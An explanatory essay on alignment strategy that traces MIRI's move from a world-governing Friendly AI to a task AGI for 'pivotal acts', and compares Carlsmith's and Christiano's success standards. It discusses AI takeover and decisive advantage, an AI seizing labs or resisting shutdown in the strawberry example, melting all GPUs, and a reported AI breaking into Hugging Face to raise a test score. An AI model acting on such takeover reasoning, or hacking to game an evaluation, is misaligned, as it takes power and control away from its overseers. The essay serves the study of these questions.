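# Pivotal acts, singletons and the changing standard for success in AI alignment

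## Rival AI projects and what a standard for alignment success contains

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, and above all not to seek power against them. The problem matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better, and superintelligence, which is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who study the danger fear that either kind of AI could take control of the world from humanity if it sought power for ends its developers never intended.

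Since 2001 they have drawn up plans for avoiding that outcome. Several early plans relied on one project building a single aligned AI powerful enough either to govern the future or to take one step (later called a "pivotal act") that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Most later plans include no such AI. This appears to lower the standard, because a plan without a world-governing AI does not require anyone to align one. Whether it actually does depends on what else the newer plans require.

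Even if a company aligns its own AI perfectly, that does not stop another company or a government from building a dangerous one. Old and new plans both respond to this difficulty. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows that a developer could have safe use of a superintelligence and still be too late, because a hostile AI was already loose elsewhere or because less careful developers held too much of the world's power.

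Rival projects are a practical difficulty in 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In July, an AI system broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced his company to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better by holding back together, but each does worse by holding back alone. A pause by one AI company does not stop its competitors from continuing.

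### How fast AI might pass human level

How much a rival matters depends on how far behind it is when the leader's AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, and so on how quickly AI gets there from human level. *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) calls the transition from roughly human level to strong superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties, try out new safeguards and replace the ones that fail. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and people would have to rely on existing institutions. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It could be over before anyone noticed, so the outcome would depend on preparations made beforehand.

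Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He reasoned from a model in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Human engineers supply nearly all the effort at first. After what he calls the crossover, the system supplies more than everyone else combined, and each gain in its ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

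One of Bostrom's worked cases models how fast a system's intelligence could grow. Let I stand for the system's intelligence and c for a constant effort from outside, and let recalcitrance fall in proportion to 1/I. Before the crossover, growth follows dI/dt = cI, with c set so that ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. After the crossover, the system adds its own effort, equal to I, and growth follows dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain comes within 17.9 months of the crossover. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, which means only that physical limits would have made the assumptions false by then.

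Bostrom offered the case as an illustration and admitted that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was poorly understood. The shape matters because if improvement instead gets harder in proportion to the system's ability, the same feedback produces steady growth rather than an explosion.

### How large a lead would be decisive

Bostrom defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". To gauge the leads that projects tend to have, he looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile. The second power acquired these technologies roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months after the first. With a lead of that order, a project would finish a fast takeoff before its nearest rival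 had begun one. In a slow takeoff, several projects would advance at the same time.

A moderate takeoff may or may not give one project a decisive strategic advantage. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead of its follower. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover, so the leader has a decisive strategic advantage even though the two takeoffs overlapped. By the same arithmetic, any lead longer than the final three-month stretch would leave the follower short of the crossover.

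Leads in 2026 are about this size. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reposts a passage in which Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such leads could be enough on Bostrom's assumptions, but would not be if the last stretch took two years.

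Many people doubt that any lead would be enough for one AI project to dominate. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, from AI Impacts, gives their usual reasons: sudden jumps in technology are rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, and rivals only slightly weaker than the leader will trade, steal and form coalitions against it. On this view, AI would spread much as the Industrial Revolution did. The article itself argues that even a gradual ("soft") takeoff can end with one dominant project, and Bostrom's six-month example shows one way this could happen.

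The alignment researcher Paul Christiano framed the objection in terms of size in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book. Another participant had argued that a team with a budget of a billion dollars need not outproduce the whole world, since controlling something much smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that a thousandfold rise in productivity would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Theft would not obviously close the gap either, because he thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs without serious repercussions.

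Christiano did accept that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He gave the example of a company with 0.01% of the world's resources that ends up with 90% after a drastic change in what those resources are worth. So the two largely agree on what very fast change could do, but disagree on how likely it is. Christiano thought clearer communication beforehand could make it even less likely.

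### From a lead to a singleton

A project with a decisive advantage could use it to suppress its competitors permanently. The result would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

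The concept of a singleton is wider than world government. It includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code, if enough people followed it and gave everyone else an incentive to follow it too. All of these could solve global coordination problems, including the problem of rival AI projects, because a singleton could forbid the dangerous AI. But a singleton can go bad with nothing to check it. Unlike a badly run state, it has no neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example, and surveillance technology might make it permanent.

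An actor with the power to form a singleton may choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly and let an international agency control nuclear technology. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union at the United Nations.

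In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why human organizations with a decisive advantage hold back from taking over. People seldom stake everything on a chance of doubling it, they distrust plans without precedent, and members of a conspiracy have to fear one another. An AI might have none of these inhibitions, and a large enough technological lead would also let it take over with little effort. Bostrom therefore worries more about an unaligned AI with a decisive advantage than about a government with one.

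### The acute risk period

A smaller ambition than creating a singleton is to get through the dangerous years and leave the long-term future open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, set out this view in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (2017). It calls the dangerous years the acute risk period, meaning the time during which some project could at any moment build an AI that causes a catastrophe. The period ends when something prevents or neutralizes the dangerous AI that anybody else might build, so one laboratory's success at alignment does not end it.

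MIRI argued that ending this period had to come first. It thought humanity knew very little about what the best long-run future looks like, and that people who tried to settle the question in a hurry would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It wanted a stable period afterwards so that people could improve their judgment and solve the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AI systems. It thought the most likely way to end the risk was to develop a new technology with the help of a "minimal aligned AGI", one with no more ability than the job required.

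In MIRI's account, a project needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety before a competitor catches up, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a lead long enough to give a project world domination. A six-month lead that is too short for world domination might still allow six months of safety checks.

### Six components of a success bar

A plan's success bar is the set of requirements that AI systems must meet for the plan to count as having worked. Carlsmith's rough notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), which preceded the essay of the same name, divide any such goal into six components. The examples below follow an electrician rewiring one house in a terrace, where a fire can spread from one house to the next.

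| Component | The question it settles | With the electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | What should the AI be able to do? | Rewire a whole house, or only change a socket |
| Safety properties | What must the AI not do? | Leave a live wire in the wall, or keep a copy of the front-door key |
| Elicitation | Which tasks can people get the AI to perform? | The electrician could trace the fault, but the customer must get that skill applied to it |
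| Competitiveness | How does the method compare with other ways of getting the same capability? | Safe wiring at a tenth above the careless price, or at three times the price |
| Verification | How sure do people want to be that the AI meets the four requirements above? | An inspector tests every circuit, or the customer takes the electrician's word |
| Scaling | How sure do people want to be that the method would also work on more capable AI? | Whether precautions that suit a house would suit a power station |

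AIs have capabilities that their developers cannot elicit more often than the table may suggest. For example, an AI might be able to do excellent alignment research while its developers have no way of getting it to do any. Safety properties do not require that the AI share human values. Carlsmith's main one is that the AI takes no part in a takeover, which developers can secure by keeping AI systems out of positions from which they could take over, by giving them motives that lead them not to try, or by making sure that an attempt fails.

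The standard accounts for rival projects by requiring safety to be competitive. A careful developer gains little if safe AI is so burdensome to build that others build the dangerous kind. Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes two levels of this requirement. "Adequately competitive safety" means that the extra burden of safety, which researchers call the alignment tax, is low enough to avert disaster given the existing competitors. "Fully competitive safety" means that the tax is so low that a careful developer could keep pace with even extremely reckless competitors, up to the most powerful AI that anyone could build. Better information or shared safety techniques can make reckless competitors more careful, so the adequate level can become easier to reach without any change in the AI.

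Verification differs from the rest because it concerns what people know. In the *Notes*, Carlsmith points out that an AI could be perfectly safe without anyone being able to show it, so strictly speaking a plan can succeed without verification. But developers still have to decide whether to switch the system on, and in practice a plan that doesn't let them check whether it is safe relies on luck.

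Two plans to "align the AI" can have very little in common on these six points. The *Notes* mention two standards that Carlsmith does not adopt. Under one, developers learn to build an AI to which people would happily give almost unlimited power. Under the other, they build an AGI that performs some feat with a strawberry that only extremely advanced technology could achieve, with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. Carlsmith's own standard centres on avoiding a takeover while gaining the main benefits of superintelligence.

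The unlimited-power standard requires the AI to remain safe even when nobody can stop it. Verification has to be very strong because mistakes could not be corrected, and the method has to keep working as the AI becomes more capable. Elicitation hardly matters, because an AI with that much power acts on its own judgment. Competitiveness matters only until the AI is in charge.

The strawberry standard also requires capabilities well beyond any human engineer's, but it allows a chance of disaster close to 50%. Developers have to elicit only one task, and their method need not work on anything more capable. The standard doesn't address rivals, so a developer could meet it in full and still be in the acute risk period immediately afterward, unless the one task happened to stop everyone else.

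## 2001–2021: From an AI that governs the future to an AI that does one task

The two standards that Carlsmith declined to adopt resemble two successive plans held by researchers at MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Until about 2014, they hoped for an AI that could safely govern the future. By 2017 they recommended an AI that would do only the few tasks needed to end the acute risk period. Both plans relied on one project building one decisive AI.

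### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, set out the first plan in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term covered every AI that could make real-world plans to achieve goals, including any that became far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky thought an AI might become that intelligent very quickly by improving itself. He therefore ruled out safety measures that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which might work well at first but would fail completely later. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

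Programmers could not write down the right action for every situation, so the AI would have to work it out. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer deaths but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to the safer side, even if its programmers had guessed wrong. The same AI should behave equally well if people put it in charge of all the matter in a solar system. Yudkowsky called such a future the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network.

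### What humanity would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI with that much power should act on what humanity would want on reflection. Researchers now use the term "sovereign AI" for an AI like this, which acts on its own judgment over the long term to steer the whole future.

Yudkowsky's starting example is Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the person they wish to be. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill.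 The decision would horrify the person Fred hopes to become, so it is not part of his extrapolated volition.

The AI would do this for everyone alive. It would also model how people would change by living and arguing with one another, and would act where the results agreed. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a confused preference held by 60%. Preventing something would need less agreement than bringing it about.

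Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated volition could replace it with a better procedure, or with something that was not an AI at all. The programmers therefore did not have to settle moral questions for everyone, or get the procedure exactly right the first time. He rejected letting each person's volition act separately, because separate volitions could never rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

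He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over what the first superintelligence would do. He asked what advice he would give terrorists who were programming one and honestly did not want to ruin the future, and resolved to follow that advice himself. He treated the proposal as provisional, declaring part of the essay obsolete within days of writing it and saying he might scrap the whole idea the next year.

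Yudkowsky thought it was harder to specify any goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident than to choose the aim. For example, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. The programmers also had to keep the AI's goal stable while it rewrote its own code, which he thought was relatively straightforward in theory.

Yudkowsky thought that wiping out humanity would be easier than building a Friendly AI, and would keep getting easier. He expected cheaper computing power to let careless people build a self-improving AI by trial and error, but not to help anyone make one Friendly. The Friendly AI project therefore had to raise the money, find the people, solve every problem and switch on its AI "before anyone else throws something together".

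### What the first plan required

The plan set very high requirements for most of the six components of a success bar. It required the highest possible capability profile, because the AI had to understand what billions of people would want on reflection and be powerful enough to act on it no matter what anyone else did.

This AI was supposed to take power, so staying out of power could not be one of its safety properties. Its goal had to be right and stay right, however much the AI changed itself. Yudkowsky added one safeguard for the case where people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. Instead of guessing, the young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way.

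As under the unlimited-power standard, elicitation hardly mattered, and competitiveness mattered only until the AI was in charge. The scaling requirement was as demanding as the capability requirement, because the 2001 rule against relying on limited intelligence meant the method had to work at every level of intelligence the AI might reach.

Yudkowsky seemed most worried about how to verify that a Friendly AI worked. He proposed a general rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. The programmers would therefore have to confirm that the AI was better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI worked. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the future the AI intended and answer only yes or no.

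But even a good future would contain something that horrified the judge. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of the America of 2000 would have appalled Americans of 1800, and that interracial marriage would have appalled even most abolitionists. A judge with a veto might therefore block a good outcome, but without a judge the programmers' mistakes would stand. Yudkowsky left open whether there should be one.

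### Who was to build it

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay described what he himself planned to do if he solved the technical problems. By October 2013 his position was a little broader. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013) is the transcript of a discussion that he and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, had with Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher; Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the funder Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing finished results to some random AGI project thirty years later. He said the AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but its builders would need far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed, and would have to design for safety from the start.

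The guests doubted that safety had to go in so early. Steinhardt suggested that the more technical research was done on safety, the later in the process developers could add it. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained by statistical learning. Yudkowsky was not very worried about parts that only form beliefs. He worried about parts that choose actions, and most about parts that let the AI modify itself, because one error there could permanently change its goals.

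He also doubted that testing could show a superintelligence to be safe. If a barrel holds good and bad parts, a thousand draws tell you a lot about the next one. But a superintelligence would act in circumstances its tests had not included. Yudkowsky did not believe that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance of success, and he wanted a probability much closer to 100%. Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine tests, proofs and backup hardware because failure costs so much. The others pointed out ways in which that comparison understated the problem's difficulty.

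### Wei Dai's retrospective

Wei Dai began arguing against this plan in 2004 and did so again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). By then MIRI had given up the plan, mainly because alignment had proved so technically difficult. Dai argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew in 2013, and would have been bad even if alignment had been easy.

Dai's first reason was that the team would have built its own controversial metaethics (a theory of what moral claims mean and what makes them true) into a superintelligence. The 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* had already asked why a Friendly AI team should expect to solve many different philosophical problems completely and correctly, given how past attempts had gone.

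Dai's next objection was that a small team could not be confident of finding all of what Dai calls illegible safety problems, which people cannot easily notice or explain to others. A careful team would therefore never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did would be reckless. Dai gave an example from cryptography, where some encryption methods with published security proofs have turned out to be insecure because a proof rested on a false assumption, even though a whole field with every incentive to find errors had examined them. A small team working fast and in secret would get far less scrutiny on a much harder problem.

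Dai's other three reasons concerned people outside the team. A successful project would have given a few people the power to remake or destroy the world. Most of the world would not have agreed to that, so the team would have had to break widely held ethical rules. And by talking about building such an AI, MIRI inspired competitors, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

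Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied, partly, he said, as devil's advocate. He distinguished MIRI's attempt to build a Friendly AI from its efforts to publicize the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to an investor. Neither event depended on MIRI trying to build anything, and Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail.

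Byrnes thought Dai's other four problems would affect every AGI project, and that even a large international laboratory would improvise its philosophy, miss hidden dangers, give key staff a chance to seize power and put the whole world at risk without the world's consent. As he understood it, the argument for MIRI's plan was that it was very bad but every other plan was worse.

Dai preferred to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for example by cloning or embryo selection, so that more capable people could work on the problem. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that having more of them would probably speed up both.

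The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can prevent or substantially delay superintelligence. If someone will build it regardless, faults common to every project are no reason to prefer one over another, but if delay is possible, they are a strong reason to wait. Dai's point about secrecy holds in either case, because a small hidden team gets less outside scrutiny than a large open one.

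Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the history. He remembered MIRI trying to make progress on alignment, build a research field and improve the judgment of the people in charge. He saw a huge ethical difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever would build a very powerful AI anyway. Dai removed the words "take over the world" from the post but maintained that there had been an earlier plan to build a sovereign AI. The early essays support Dai. In the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky's position is somewhere between the two descriptions, since he wanted a like-minded project to build the AI but did not insist that it be MIRI.

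### The move to a task AGI

The task AGI, a powerful AI that does only the specific jobs people assign it, replaced the sovereign. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already distinguished a sovereign from a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next one.

MIRI probably changed its mind gradually between 2014 and 2017, though the change is hard to date exactly. The October 2013 conversation was still about a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a later LessWrong post. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI listed task-directed AGI and ways to limit its scope among the topics it planned to write about. By December 2017, MIRI's published account of how things could go well included task-directed AGI. One participant in the discussion of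 Dai's post remembered an intentional switch around 2016 but wasn't sure of the year.

MIRI never published a full account of why it switched, but several considerations favored the change. One was its fear of settling the long-run future in a hurry, and another was that time might be short. In its 2017 update, MIRI reported that its researchers, though far from agreement, gave a moderately higher chance to AGI arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. A project that has just learned how to build AGI may also have only a year or two before others learn too, which is very little time to teach an AI what all of humanity would want on reflection.

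A limited task may not be easier to specify. To tell an AI to do one job "without bad side effects", its developers have to convey what counts as bad, which may depend on many human values. "What this person wants" might have a simpler mathematical definition. The reply is that people do not have tidy preferences for an AI to read off. Developers would have to teach the AI about human wishes in safe, familiar situations and then rely on it in dangerous, unfamiliar ones. An AI that has learned to do as it is told and then stop at least leaves people able to correct it.

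### What counts as a pivotal act

A task AGI is worth building only if some task it can do would end the danger. Yudkowsky called such a task a pivotal act and deliberately defined the term strictly, as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition, now on LessWrong, is "guarded", meaning that it comes with warnings against stretching it. Yudkowsky included them because he expected people whose favourite project mattered less than they had thought to argue that it was still relevant somehow.

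Yudkowsky tested the definition on an AI that seems very safe. The AI sits in a sealed box and can only offer proofs, within the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem has a proof. This leaves the AI almost no way to influence anyone, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Yudkowsky did not think the AI's contributions to mathematics, and through it to alignment research, would be enough, because mathematics has many other sources of progress and the race to build AGI would go on as before. He added that a sufficiently clever use for the AI would change his mind.

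Another imagined AI does qualify. Its developers forbid it to model human minds in any detail, but it can design and build molecular machines. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as accurate, high-speed simulations. They then scan fifty researchers and run the simulations 10,000 times faster than life, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day.

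The fifty researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the scans alone would not save the world. The act counts as pivotal because it greatly improves the odds. Instead of racing everyone else at the same speed, the researchers would have practically unlimited time to check their work. They would also be the only simulated researchers, so their contribution would not be a small addition to a large pool.

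Yudkowsky also compared AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster, and dealing continues until an ace comes up or another card stops the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but is not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealing by 1%. The definition is clearest at the extremes and sets no exact boundary between them. It leaves out most of what people value if they think safety will come from many modest improvements.

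Yudkowsky's examples of events that would not be pivotal included curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. After any of these, other projects could still build a dangerous AI.

Originally, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as good events, so an AI that destroyed humanity would have caused a pivotal event. This made questions about the easiest pivotal act confusing, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the definition changed to cover only good events. Disasters were now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" became the term for both.

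The term had begun to spread by then. The LessWrong post on the term's specific meaning criticized people for using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to use the time, but otherwise only postpones the danger. For instance, a six-year delay would be enough if a separate project were certain to succeed within that time.

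### The chain of December 2017

In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI made the task AGI part of a larger argument. It started from a good outcome, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question for each answer. This produced a chain of eight steps, each depending on the next.

1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about, with good outcomes for all sentient beings.
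2. To do this well, people first need a stable period.
3. A stable period can begin only when the acute risk period has ended.
4. To end the acute risk period, somebody needs a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought that several future technologies might do this, but did not name them.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology in time is to have task-directed AGI systems develop it. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. It also thought that a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough.
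6. That requires somebody to build a minimal aligned AGI.
7. Two conditions make this possible. A well-run project must have a technical lead, and its developers must understand in detail how their system thinks.
8. For developers to have that understanding, leading researchers must steer early towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take years of extra work to align afterwards, if it was possible at all.

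Some readers thought the chain was MIRI's own work plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was working on the eighth link and was not trying to build an AGI. It thought other routes to a good outcome were less likely, but likely enough to deserve some of the world's effort.

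### Minimal capabilities, maximal care

Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible. Bensinger explained that "minimal" applies only to the capabilities. He said developers should make alignment their top priority, build in a wide safety margin, and give the system no more ability than the job needs, because each additional ability also has to be aligned and could go wrong.

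A good design should still work, or at least fail safely, if the AI turned out to be much smarter than its developers intended. One reader asked whether developers could deal with a known flaw that would appear only at larger scale by keeping the AI small. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this with its first AGI would probably be in a very bad position, and that an AI that never looks for dangerous solutions is better than one that looks for them and fails because it has too little hardware. The 2001 rule against depending on limited intelligence therefore still applied under the new plan.

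The same discussion raised the question of whether the minimal aligned AGI would come first and build a task AGI, which would then prepare the way for a sovereign. "Minimal aligned AGI" and "task AGI" seem to describe the same machine, with "task" referring to how people use it and "minimal" to how much it can do.

### An operationally adequate project

MIRI also set requirements for the people who would build the AI, and called a project that met them "operationally adequate". Such a project would have strong security against spies and leaks, keep its research private, have enough resources, and put much of its effort into alignment. Its staff would need a security mindset, the habit of asking which hidden assumption could make a system fail.

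Bensinger later explained two further, less obvious criteria. "Trustworthy command" meant that everyone in the chain of command understood how difficult and dangerous alignment was, and that non-technical leaders could not interfere if technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. "Commitment to the common good" meant caring about people alive today and the long-term future, and being humble enough not to carry out every idea that seemed good. In December 2017, MIRI believed no existing project met all the criteria.

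The requirement to understand the system was just as strict. Developers had to be able to explain all the computation that contributed to its general intelligence, by saying what problem each part solved and why the parts were safe together. They had to state and check every assumption behind that explanation, and accept only changes that kept the system understandable. Muehlhauser had predicted in the 2013 conversation that the fastest route to AGI would be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. A project that insisted on understanding everything would probably be slower than one that did not, so it would need a large lead.

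### Strawberries and melted chips

Two examples became common ways of indicating the minimum level of ability. In the first, which Yudkowsky devised, the AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell for cell, though not necessarily molecule for molecule, and then do nothing else. No human engineer can make such a pair. An AI that could would probably need to invent a way to build living tissue cell by cell, and an AI able to invent that could presumably invent many other things, including weapons.

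The second half of the instruction tests alignment, because an AI that cared only about the strawberries might seize laboratories to improve its chances, or stop people from switching it off before it finished. The strawberries stand in for a real pivotal task of similar difficulty, so people can discuss the engineering without first agreeing on what the AI should do to the world.

The other example is an AI that melts all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. A participant in the 2025 discussion remembered researchers at MIRI talking about this as a possible pivotal act. The participant had asked whether using AI to make billions of dollars would be enough, and the answer was that the act had to be much bigger. GPUs are spread across the world, and their owners, including governments, would defend them. To reach nearly all of them, an AI would need technology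 that nobody could stop, such as tiny machines that spread everywhere. Yudkowsky later argued that any AI able to perform a pivotal act would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

Dai objected that destroying the existing GPUs would not work even if the AI could do it, because people would start making new ones the next day. Dai also noted that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind, which he had kept secret. If the objection is right, the AI would have to keep destroying new chips until people had solved alignment. That would be a long-term job of policing the world, much closer to what a sovereign does than to a single task. Scanning fifty researchers has less of this problem, since they might solve alignment before anyone else built an AGI.

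### How far the bar had fallen

By 2017 every component of the requirements had changed, and the largest reductions were in the capabilities and values the AI needed.

| Component | Sovereign AI, 2001–2004 | Minimal aligned AGI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | Steer the whole future and work out what humanity would want | Develop one technology that ends the acute risk period |
| Safety properties | Hold the right goal permanently, through any amount of self-modification | Do the assigned tasks without seizing power or causing disaster |
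| Elicitation | One instruction at the start | A small set of science and engineering tasks |
| Competitiveness | Finish before any careless rival | Keep a lead long enough for extensive safety work |
| Verification | Near-certainty before switching on, perhaps with a Last Judge | A full account of how the system thinks |
| Scaling | Work at every level of intelligence | Work, or fail safely, if the AI is smarter than planned |

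The AI no longer had to know what humanity would want on reflection. People would work that out later, during the stable period, and could then build a sovereign if they still wanted one. MIRI had postponed the harder problem, which removed its deadline, but the first AI would still be hard to build. An AI that can copy a strawberry cell by cell is far more capable than any human engineer, and its developers would have to get it right with little chance to correct a serious mistake.

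Whether a limited AI could be competitive depended on how AI developed. The participant who remembered the talk of melting GPUs also recalled that people at MIRI expected a sudden jump in ability. The first project to make the jump would be so far ahead that it could use a limited AI, much less efficient than the best it could have built, and still act before anyone caught up. Without such a jump, a project that followed MIRI's advice could lose its lead while its developers were still checking their system.

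In 2017, MIRI still expected one project to end the danger with one AI. The standard for success had already dropped once, from an AI fit to govern the future to one fit to do a few tasks, without anyone having to give up the plan for a single pivotal act. MIRI has since made policy work a higher priority than research, and it wants governments to agree internationally on a halt (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, 2024).

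## 2016–2021: Plans that spread safety over many competing systems

While MIRI was working out its plan for a task AGI, other researchers were planning for a world in which many developers have powerful AI and none of them dominates. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, began circulating drafts of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) in December 2016, a year before MIRI published its eight-step chain. Paul Christiano developed another plan over roughly the same years. Neither plan ever included a pivotal act, so only MIRI and the people who shared its outlook abandoned the idea.

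### Deferring to people one step at a time

Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before he moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). His plan began from a different idea than Yudkowsky's of what an aligned AI has to know. Yudkowsky's sovereign AI needed the right goal from the start, because an AI tends to keep the goal and ways of reasoning it begins with. For example, if it starts with a faulty rule for weighing evidence, it will use that rule to evaluate the rule itself.

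Christiano hoped to get around this with an AI that defers to people. It could begin with mistaken ideas about probability or decision-making and still do well in the end, because people would keep correcting it. It would need to know what its user wants it to do next, including that the user wants to stay informed and able to correct it, but not what humanity wants in the long run.

In the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), Wei Dai quoted Christiano's earlier writing on three ways to build such an AI. The first AI takes the action its user would most approve of. The second does what the user would tell it to do. The third learns the user's immediate aims, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without adding new ones, and acts on those.

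None of the three can do much better than the person it learns from, so Christiano used them as one stage in a repeated process he called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification stage, a person works with several copies of the current AI, splitting a hard question into easier ones until the copies can answer each piece. The team should answer better than the person could alone. In the distillation stage, developers train a new AI to imitate the team while using much less time and computation. Copies of the new AI then assist the person in the next round. In every round, the supervising team should be more capable than the AI in training, and so able to judge its work.

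In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well. If they always reject proposals they don't understand, they permanently rule out much of what the AI could do for them. A developer who did this would probably fall behind one who did not. Christiano expected people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

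### Keeping pace with unaligned AI

Christiano wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software, manage armies and help governments make policy about as well as unaligned AI would, so that people using it could keep up with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted it to help with alignment research and with agreements between laboratories. He did not think anyone had to say in advance which job would save the world, and in 2022 he criticized pivotal acts directly.

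For Christiano, the goal of alignment research was therefore to build competitive AI that does not take power from people. A method that made AI safe but much less useful would not meet this goal.

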